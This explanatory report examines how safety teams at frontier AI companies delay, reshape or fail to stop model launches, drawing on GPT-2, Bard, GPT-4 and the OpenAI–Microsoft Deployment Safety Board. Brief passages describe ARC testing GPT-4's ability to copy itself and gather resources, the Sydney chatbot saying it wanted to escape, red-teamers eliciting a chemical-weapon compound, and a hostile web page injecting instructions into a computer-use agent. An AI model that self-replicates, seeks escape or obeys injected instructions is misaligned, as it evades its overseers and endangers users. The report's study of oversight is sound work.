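# The power of AI safety teams to delay or block model launches

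## How a model launch is decided and what it means to stop one

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Each largely decides for itself when a model is ready for use outside the company. All of them employ people who test models for danger, build safeguards or advise on whether a model is ready to release. These people make up a company's *safety team*, whichever departments they work in. Since 2023 the companies have published *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which safeguards particular dangerous abilities require and who decides.

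Most of these policies promise, often with hedges, that the company will not release a model without adequate safeguards. To keep that promise, someone has to conclude that the model is not ready and tell a superior who may have a launch date, waiting customers and a rival about to release. This report examines what happens when safety staff say no.

### From training run to general release

A *launch* is the moment a model becomes available outside the company, whether to a few partners (a limited release) or to everyone (a general release). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process leading to a launch into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each contains several steps, and the steps overlap.

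Before a launch, a company trains the model, first on a very large body of text and other data and then with reinforcement learning, in which good attempts at a task earn a reward. Engineers save copies along the way and pick one as the candidate for launch. Safety conditions can apply even this early. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while engineers hardened its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A pause like that can delay every later step, even though nobody has yet been asked to decide on a launch.

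Staff then begin to use the model themselves, often to write code. This carries risk because the model may now have access to the company's own computers. A company usually describes its precautions in a *system card*, the document it publishes with a model to report safety tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran alignment tests on Astra, its flagship model, before internal use. These tests check whether a model stays within the limits its operators set, and a failure could have blocked internal use. A period of restricted use followed before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

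Meanwhile the safety team tests what the model could do if misused. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, describes the process. Testers first run automated tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, since refusals would hide the abilities they are looking for. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly expands existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented new way. Reviewers who want more evidence can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies in biology or attacks on the model by human experts. No score decides the result by itself,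 because OpenAI makes an overall judgement on all the evidence. Safety staff therefore have considerable discretion well before any argument about a launch date.

Safeguards are meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse, automated monitors that catch misuse, and limits on who gets access. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and staff then attack them to see how well they hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for instance, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't show whether 91.5 percent is enough, so somebody has to judge how much danger remains and whether the company should accept it.

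Outside testers may come in before the launch decision, after it, or not at all. OpenAI provides for independent tests where it thinks a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced on-site work by four outside organisations: METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' inner workings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months and cover several models at once. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. This timetable does not by itself delay any particular launch.

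*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules that determine whether, how and under what conditions a company releases a system. At OpenAI, the *Safety Advisory Group* (SAG), an internal group that advises leadership, reviews the test results and the account of the safeguards. It can recommend the launch, request more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Its listed options do not include an outright recommendation against launching. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

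Access often widens in stages after that. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and later to people doing defensive work. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, is more permissive in those areas. So a model can be on sale to the public while some of its capabilities remain in limited release. Under OpenAI's framework, a change made after launch, such as letting customers retrain the model, can also trigger another review.

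### Who takes part

The safety team supplies most of the evidence for a launch decision. The product team, which plans the features, price and date, does the most to push the launch forward. Security engineers, researchers and lawyers also give their views. The chief executive settles disagreements among these groups, and the board of directors oversees the chief executive, usually by reviewing decisions after management has made them.

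A company can have a rule about launches without having a person with the power to enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the two separately. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 75 percent for its go/no-go protocol, which requires it to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of safeguards. It scored zero for naming an owner for each major risk, although it has a governance board of four senior officers. Someone still has to declare that the safeguards fall short while colleagues are preparing the announcement.

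### The ladder of power

At the lowest level of involvement, a person is only informed. Anthropic has committed to sharing its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, though ordinarily only two people approve them.

A *recommendation right* is a right to be heard before someone else makes the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has this right, but OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" because leadership can decide without its participation.

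A *sign-off* is an approval that a launch is supposed to have before it goes ahead. It gives its holder less power if a superior can override it, for example if a head of security must approve every release but the chief executive may grant exceptions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its policy, has a strong form of sign-off. The officer approves relevant launch decisions and, together with the chief executive, makes the "ultimate determination" on a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. Anthropic's procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two. The written procedure clearly requires the officer's approval, but it is harder to know whether a refusal would hold if the chief executive were determined to launch.

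A *veto* is a power to stop a launch, where nobody involved in the launch can override the decision. Anthropic's policy comes close to creating one in a single situation. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision. These powers belong to bodies above management, and neither company's document clearly gives the safety team a veto.

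People can influence a launch without any formal right to stop it. A researcher whom the chief executive trusts may delay one with a single conversation, and people can threaten to resign or talk to a reporter. Formal rights may also go unused, because a researcher whose signature is required may never dare withhold it. Control over evidence is another source of power. The SAG cannot forbid a launch, but it can ask for another round of tests, which takes time. It also makes the final decision, in ambiguous cases, on whether a model falls under OpenAI's framework.

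OpenAI's leadership also influences the SAG, since it appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The framework commits the group to seek recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the danger. That is reasonable, since a launch shouldn't be held up for a fault that a small repair would fix, but it also inclines the group towards recommending changes to launches rather than stopping them.

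### Reshape, delay, block, bypass, overrule

Press reports tend to run together several quite different outcomes of a safety objection.

*Reshaping* a launch means letting it go ahead with changes, such as more safeguards, fewer features or fewer users. *Delaying* a launch means moving it past its planned date because the model or its safeguards have not met a safety condition. A launch can be both delayed and reshaped. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while staff strengthened protections, and it then restricted who could use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

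To *block* is to stop a particular model version from launching at all. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If the company fixes the fault and launches a successor, the original version remains blocked, though customers may notice only a slightly longer wait for a new model.

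The other two words describe ways a safety team can fail to delay or block a launch. To *bypass* a review is to launch without holding it when the rules require it. To *overrule* a review is to hold it and then launch against its advice. A bypass always breaks a rule, but overruling may not. For example, OpenAI's chief executive could hear the SAG's objections and launch anyway without violating the group's right to make recommendations. In hard cases, whether a launch is a bypass depends on the wording of the rules. OpenAI's leadership may act without the SAG, so launching before the group had given its opinion would not clearly be a bypass, but launching without the capability tests that the framework requires would be.

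### One launch, three weeks late

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June but releases it on 22 June, without a planned feature that would have let the model operate a user's computer. Real cases like this hypothetical one are hard to interpret from outside the company.

In one version of events, the safety team reports on 28 May that testers can still get the model to give dangerous help with biology more often than the company's limit allows. The servers and marketing are ready, but the chief executive holds the launch until a repaired version passes the test on 19 June. This is a safety delay. The missing computer feature didn't contribute to it, because the product team had already dropped that feature in April for being too slow.

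The same three-week slip would instead be a product delay if the company were short of computing power until 20 June and the feature crashed too often to sell. The safety team might use the extra weeks to run more tests, and a spokesperson might later mention "additional safety testing". That would be true, but the launch would have slipped even without the testing.

Suppose a product team removes a feature from a model and launches it three weeks late. The launch was reshaped for safety if the team removed the feature because the safety team objected to it, perhaps because a hostile web page could give the model instructions while it was operating someone's computer. The delay may have a different cause. If a shortage of computing power caused it, the company reshaped the launch for safety but delayed it for business reasons. If engineers needed the three weeks to remove the feature safely,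 the company both reshaped and delayed the launch for safety.

The same two dates would even fit a defeat for the safety team. The team may have asked to wait until August and got only three weeks because the chief executive overruled it. Or engineers may have swapped in a newer copy of the model on 20 June without the review that company rules required, which would be a bypass.

These stories differ in whether the model would have launched on 1 June, with the feature included, if the safety team had raised no objection. Answering that requires the original launch date, the safety condition the model failed, and some evidence that everything else was ready. If the servers and the safeguards were both late, even people inside the company may not have a clear answer.

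Outsiders seldom have any of this. The 1 June date was in an internal calendar, and a company has little reason to announce a date it has missed. A system card mainly covers the released model and its safeguards, and need not record what the safety team asked for but didn't get. OpenAI commits to publishing test results and its reasoning for a major launch, subject to redaction, but its provision for requesting a summary of the SAG's recommendation is for employees. An outsider can sometimes check a claimed delay against earlier documents or the accounts of people who were there, but the company's own announcement is rarely enough. Even *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI reported a delay on safety grounds, gave no date on which Astra would otherwise have launched.

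## Models held back before formal rules existed, 2019 to early 2023

In February 2019, more than four years before AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. No safety team had written authority to stop the launch, and none seems to have needed it. OpenAI had no product that depended on GPT-2, and the announcement names both the researchers who built the model and colleagues who worked on policy.

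### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuse the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss how to publish such models.

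By May this had become a policy of *staged release*, in which OpenAI put out larger and larger versions and watched what people did with each. It released versions with 124 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI had first given the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million. Selected outside researchers could study the larger versions before the public had them.

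Some of the findings weighed against releasing GPT-2. In its August update, OpenAI reported a study in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist might. Automatic detectors were right a little over 90 percent of the time, but OpenAI thought they would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate to be usable. The company wrote that the research on persuasion made it more cautious about releasing models. In the same update, it released a version of GPT-2 half the size of the full model.

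OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so there was less to gain from withholding it. It said a partner's findings, or misuse of the August version, could still change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't specify any result that would. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was only mildly reassuring, because the full model had not been public until then and a successful campaign of fake articles would be hard to spot.

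Some AI researchers dismissed the exercise as a publicity stunt, and a model supposedly too dangerous to release does attract attention. OpenAI answered that it was experimenting with how to publish risky research, and it had admitted from the start that it was not sure the decision was right. The months of staged releases and outside studies give that answer some support. MIT Technology Review noted that the first public version was only 8 percent of the size of the full model, so OpenAI did keep most of it back for a time. But a sincere precaution can also be good publicity, and the releases can't show how much each motive mattered.

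### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google described its chatbot Meena in a 2020 research paper. The team behind it wanted at least a limited release, like GPT-2's, but Google's leadership refused, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots, said leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and barred wider releases, but said only that it had done so for various reasons.

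The team then built a stronger version, LaMDA. Two of the team's researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, asked Google to give outside researchers access, add the chatbot to its voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the pair to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

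Current and former employees told the Journal that, besides safety, executives worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the plan when his conclusions caused internal controversy. Google said his concerns had no merit.

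Google therefore blocked a chatbot for several years, partly on safety grounds. But the executives who made the decision also had a profitable business to protect, and the caution that reviewers wanted suited that business. It is hard to know how much effect a safety objection would have had without this commercial interest.

### An early Claude

In 2022 Anthropic was a start-up of roughly 50 people. Its founders included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both put their names to the GPT-2 announcement. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, places the decision in the summer and attributes it to Amodei, the chief executive, who worried about setting off a race to build more powerful systems.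 OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

In these accounts, Amodei held Claude back because he worried about what competitors would do if they saw it, and Claude had not failed a safety test. His reason weakened once a competitor had released a similar product. Anthropic said it later released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

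In an interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had probably gained a few months in return. He had told Perrigo that he suspected it was the right choice, though "not totally clear-cut". Nearly all the evidence for this case comes from Anthropic and its chief executive, who benefit from a reputation for restraint. Anthropic also never announced a launch date that Claude then missed.

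### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 before launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. In between, it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. Some people in India had used a version of GPT-4 before the launch, in a test that Microsoft ran without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how, during those seven months, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to look for dangerous behaviour in early versions of the model. Recruitment began in August. For *OpenAI's red team*, in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts and found that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, and that most were paid about $100 an hour. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got GPT-4 to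 suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With added tools, the model also found somewhere to make the compound.

OpenAI used such findings to retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests and built automated filters to catch misuse. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But not all the experts found the unprotected model alarming. Lauren Kahn, who studies how technology affects the risk of war, tested GPT-4 for about 10 hours, mostly without safeguards. She told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that most of the danger came from malicious people who already had other tools.

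The testing clearly reshaped GPT-4's launch, but it is less certain whether it caused a delay. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it feared speeding up a race between developers. But it gave no earlier date on which GPT-4 would otherwise have come out, and some of the work, such as reducing false statements, also improved the product. OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. The system card reports this forecast but not whether it affected the launch date.

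The outside testers had little authority over the launch, as one set of tests shows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources on its own. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this, but OpenAI did not give it the final version, which was better in some relevant respects. The system card says ARC would have to test that version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. If ARC's approval had been required, the launch would have had to wait for those tests. Instead, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and listed them as a next step.

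### What ChatGPT's success changed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the following April it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. When Google decided against releasing Meena, nobody could say how many people would have used it, but executives with unreleased chatbots could now see how many users a rival had gained by launching first.

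Google's leadership declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* recounts press reports from January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take with releases. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. In a recording the Times reviewed, one attendee recalled his message as "Let's get in line", though some of the executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

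Microsoft was in just as much of a hurry. In 2022, its ethics staff and other employees warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, but the company launched it in February 2023 in its search engine, Bing. The next month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. He added that the first company was sometimes only weeks ahead of the rest. Microsoft also laid off the remaining members of one of its main ethics teams that month, though its head of responsible AI said that hundreds of employees still worked on the subject.

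Moving fast could also be expensive. Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in a public demonstration in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the mistake cut the market value of Google's parent company by about $100 billion. Google still did not abandon its stated aim of releasing Bard widely in the coming weeks.

### The Bard review

Google's Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, was responsible for reviewing products like Bard. But Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) cites two employees who said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except in some areas such as work involving children or biometrics. Google also scored products on their readiness for release. In December 2022 Gennai told her group that child safety would still need a perfect score, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough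 for fairness (reducing bias).

Many other employees tried Bard before the public could. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

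In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They believed it was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking its imminent release, according to two people familiar with the process who spoke to the Times. The same people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said Gennai overruled an evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

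Gennai gave a different account of her changes. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, since she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They had approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

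Both sides therefore accept that Gennai changed the evaluation before it reached the decision-makers. Her published explanation gives a reason for removing the recommendation. The two sides disagree about whether she made the risks look smaller. Neither newspaper quotes the document, and both descriptions could be accurate, because she could have added new risks while softening the wording of the old ones.

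If the senior leaders knew what the reviewers had recommended, they overruled the review, but if they saw only Gennai's version, the reviewers did not even get the hearing that a right to make recommendations would have given them. On Gennai's account, they had no such right in this case because Google was calling Bard an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had settled on that word for new products in the hope that the public would forgive the products' faults.

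Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, about six weeks after announcing it, so the objection delayed the launch only briefly, if at all. The objection may have helped change the form of the launch. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had capped the length of conversations and put Bard on a separate site from its search engine. But the reviewers may not deserve much of the credit, because those limits also protected Google's reputation, and Microsoft had already capped conversations with its own chatbot after some embarrassing exchanges.

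Some employees thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Two weeks after the launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that users could easily get around Bard's safeguards and make it produce false and harmful claims. Current and former Google workers told Bloomberg that the staff responsible for the safety of new products had been instructed not to get in the way of the generative AI tools in development or try to kill them.

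## The joint OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had a more formal arrangement than Google, where the staff who reviewed Bard had no clear right even to recommend against a launch. From 2021, a joint *Deployment Safety Board* (DSB) reviewed the two companies' most capable models before release. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

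In 2022 and 2023, some of those directors came to believe that models were bypassing the DSB and that Altman was not telling them the truth about it. Several people involved have since testified in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman and the company.

### What the board reviewed

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI and Microsoft set up its procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required such a review. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on had to go to the DSB before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means putting a model into a product, such as the search engine Bing, so the DSB could review the same model more than once.

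Staff at both companies prepared detailed documents for each review, recording how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal rules on responsible AI and OpenAI's experience with earlier models. Where appropriate, they included the results of outside evaluations and of attempts to make the model misbehave. The DSB also examined the model's capabilities. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. After the DSB's review, Microsoft held its own review of the finished product, because a product can have safeguards that the underlying model lacks.

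Microsoft's description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the DSB's power. It names no members, gives no voting rule or penalty, and does not specify whether both companies had to agree or whether one could release a model over the other's objection. It also refers throughout to a review, never to an approval. The description alone does not establish whether the DSB had to approve releases or could only make recommendations.

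The way people at OpenAI treated the DSB suggests that its approval was required. Altman assured the directors that the DSB had approved certain features, which would have been odd to stress if approval were optional. When OpenAI was preparing a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, the argument was over whether it was exempt from review, and an exemption would not usually be needed if review were optional.

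Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in late 2021, saw the DSB develop. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, which covers her video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, quotes her as saying that the DSB's procedures became "less slapdash" over time. The DSB was therefore probably quite informal when GPT-4 reached it.

### GPT-4 in India

Before the end of 2022, Microsoft was testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who did not know that they were using an unreleased model. The DSB had not approved the test, which was in effect a limited release at least ten weeks before the official launch.

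Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their findings, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of it from an employee, according to the New Yorker. Toner testified that she found out Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. She added, "I was used to the board not being informed about things."

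Microsoft first commented publicly on its Indian tests in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. People in India had used Sydney months earlier, and Fortune (2023) found a complaint that one of them had made on 23 November 2022. The head of the Microsoft team responsible had written on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company "began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020".

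The spokesperson's statement may be accurate, but it concerns the start of the tests and does not establish which model the chatbot was using two years later. The November complaint does not prove that GPT-4 was in use, because the user could have been talking to an older model.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later denied to The New York Times that it had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, then confirmed that it had. This is the best established of the three episodes because Microsoft's admission went against its own interest and agrees with Toner's sworn account.

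OpenAI's part in the test is less clear. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, covered the episode in a book about Altman and in an article drawn from it. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the article, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, faults Altman only for failing to tell the directors. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI objected, Microsoft ignored the objection and Altman then kept quiet. But if Altman agreed to the test, both companies bypassed the DSB, and OpenAI's advice against the test had little effect.

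People also disagree about how much the test mattered. Mowshowitz argues that it was serious because the results entered the data used to train later models and may have permanently affected them. That seems a weak reason to single out the Indian test, because far more people wrote about Sydney after the public launch in February 2023, and their articles could have entered training data just as easily. A simpler objection to the test is that Microsoft exposed the public to a model whose risks the two companies had agreed to review first.

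### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one.

This episode is the weakest evidence of the three. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and Mowshowitz both describe it, but both rely on Hagey, so they count as one account. Piedmont Exedra's report of Toner's testimony does not include it. It should still be easy to check, because the DSB worked from written documents, which should show whether it approved a feature.

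Even if Hagey's account is right, it shows only that Altman's assurance was wrong, not whether he knew that or had misunderstood what the DSB had decided. Neither summary includes his explanation or what happened to the other two enhancements. If OpenAI held them back until the DSB had approved them, nobody bypassed a review, and the DSB may have delayed part of the product. If OpenAI released them anyway, this was a second breach within a few months.

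In either case, the directors had false beliefs about the DSB's work until Toner checked. They relied on Altman to tell them what the DSB had decided, although he ran the company that wanted to release the product.

The directors had trouble getting other information about launches too. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that they had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with them (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so Altman's defenders have grounds to discount her evidence, but Toner, who has no such tie, describes the same problem.

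### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4. According to Piedmont Exedra, Toner testified that it came out without a DSB review and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one.

According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about a separate conversation in which Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She testified that this was untrue. Hagey's reporting, as summarised by Mowshowitz, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

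The same accusation appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, wrote in 2023 for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is the lawyer, Jason Kwon.

The memo mostly repeats Murati's account, so it adds little independent support. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written. He replied that every screenshot in the section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, though he had thought he knew at the time. He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge" but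 had learned no new facts that changed his view.

Eddy's questions weakened Sutskever as a witness but did not show that the DSB had reviewed the model. Murati remains the more important witness on this point because Altman made the remark to her. By 2026 she ran her own AI company, which gives her some interest in OpenAI's reputation. But in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal, according to Khaleej Times, so she was probably not inventing grounds to remove him.

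Altman may still have been right that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. The DSB's rules applied to models that reached certain capability thresholds, which the companies have not made public. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of a model the DSB had already examined, might not have reached a new threshold. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, calls the decision to skip the review "not crazy" but objects that Altman misreported the lawyer's opinion.

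David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on non-profit governance, took a stricter view of the missing review. The lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His reasoning is sound, because if a company may skip a review whenever the model later proves harmless, it can skip any review and hope. But he was giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his evidence does not help to establish them.

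The evidence that Altman misdescribed the legal advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke the DSB's rules. The dispute also exposes a gap in those rules, or at least in how people applied them. If a lawyer at one company could decide that a model was exempt, the DSB did not control which models it reviewed. Under OpenAI's later framework, such cases go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

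### The part these episodes played in Altman's dismissal

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, within weeks of the release of GPT-4 Turbo. Toner testified that the missing review had added to her concerns, but she also said that there was "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the directors' oversight.

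McCauley gave similar testimony about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about concerns that senior managers had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Much of the case against Altman had nothing to do with safety reviews. Sutskever's memo accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying", and besides the section on the DSB, it had sections on him setting executives against each other and retaliating against Murati for her criticism. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, which McCauley had never said. Mowshowitz thinks this alone justified the dismissal, and he rejects the popular story that people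 worried about AI safety carried out a coup.

The DSB episodes probably mattered to the directors mainly as examples of why they could not rely on their chief executive. That is a different reason for dismissing him than the danger of a particular model. The two concerns overlap, since directors who cannot trust what they hear about safety reviews cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. Toner made this connection in her testimony when she said that Altman had not given the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

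Altman disputes this description of his character. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Altman returned as chief executive the following Tuesday. Most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who changed sides because he feared that the company would otherwise collapse. Microsoft, which had run the Indian test without the DSB's approval, helped to bring Altman back by offering to hire him and any employees who wanted to join him. Toner, who had asked to see the DSB's approvals, left the board, as did McCauley.

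### Why a joint board is easy to bypass

Microsoft had the technical means to run GPT-4 without the DSB's approval. According to Microsoft's policy paper, OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's computers. By mid-2023, some Microsoft teams also had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times (2023). Anyone with the weights (the model's parameters) and enough computing power can run the model. The requirement for DSB approval was therefore a promise between the companies, with no technical barrier to enforce it. OpenAI could have enforced a refusal only by withholding the model or cutting off Microsoft's access, but Microsoft was supplying the computers on which OpenAI trained its next model.

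Microsoft also seems to have faced few consequences for breaking the promise. None of the accounts of the Indian test mentions a penalty. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to a contract in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, according to Piedmont Exedra. The contract was not a reward for the test, and some of the directors may not have known about the test when they approved the contract. But Microsoft had little reason to fear the DSB when it could run an unapproved test and still gain greater rights to OpenAI's technology.

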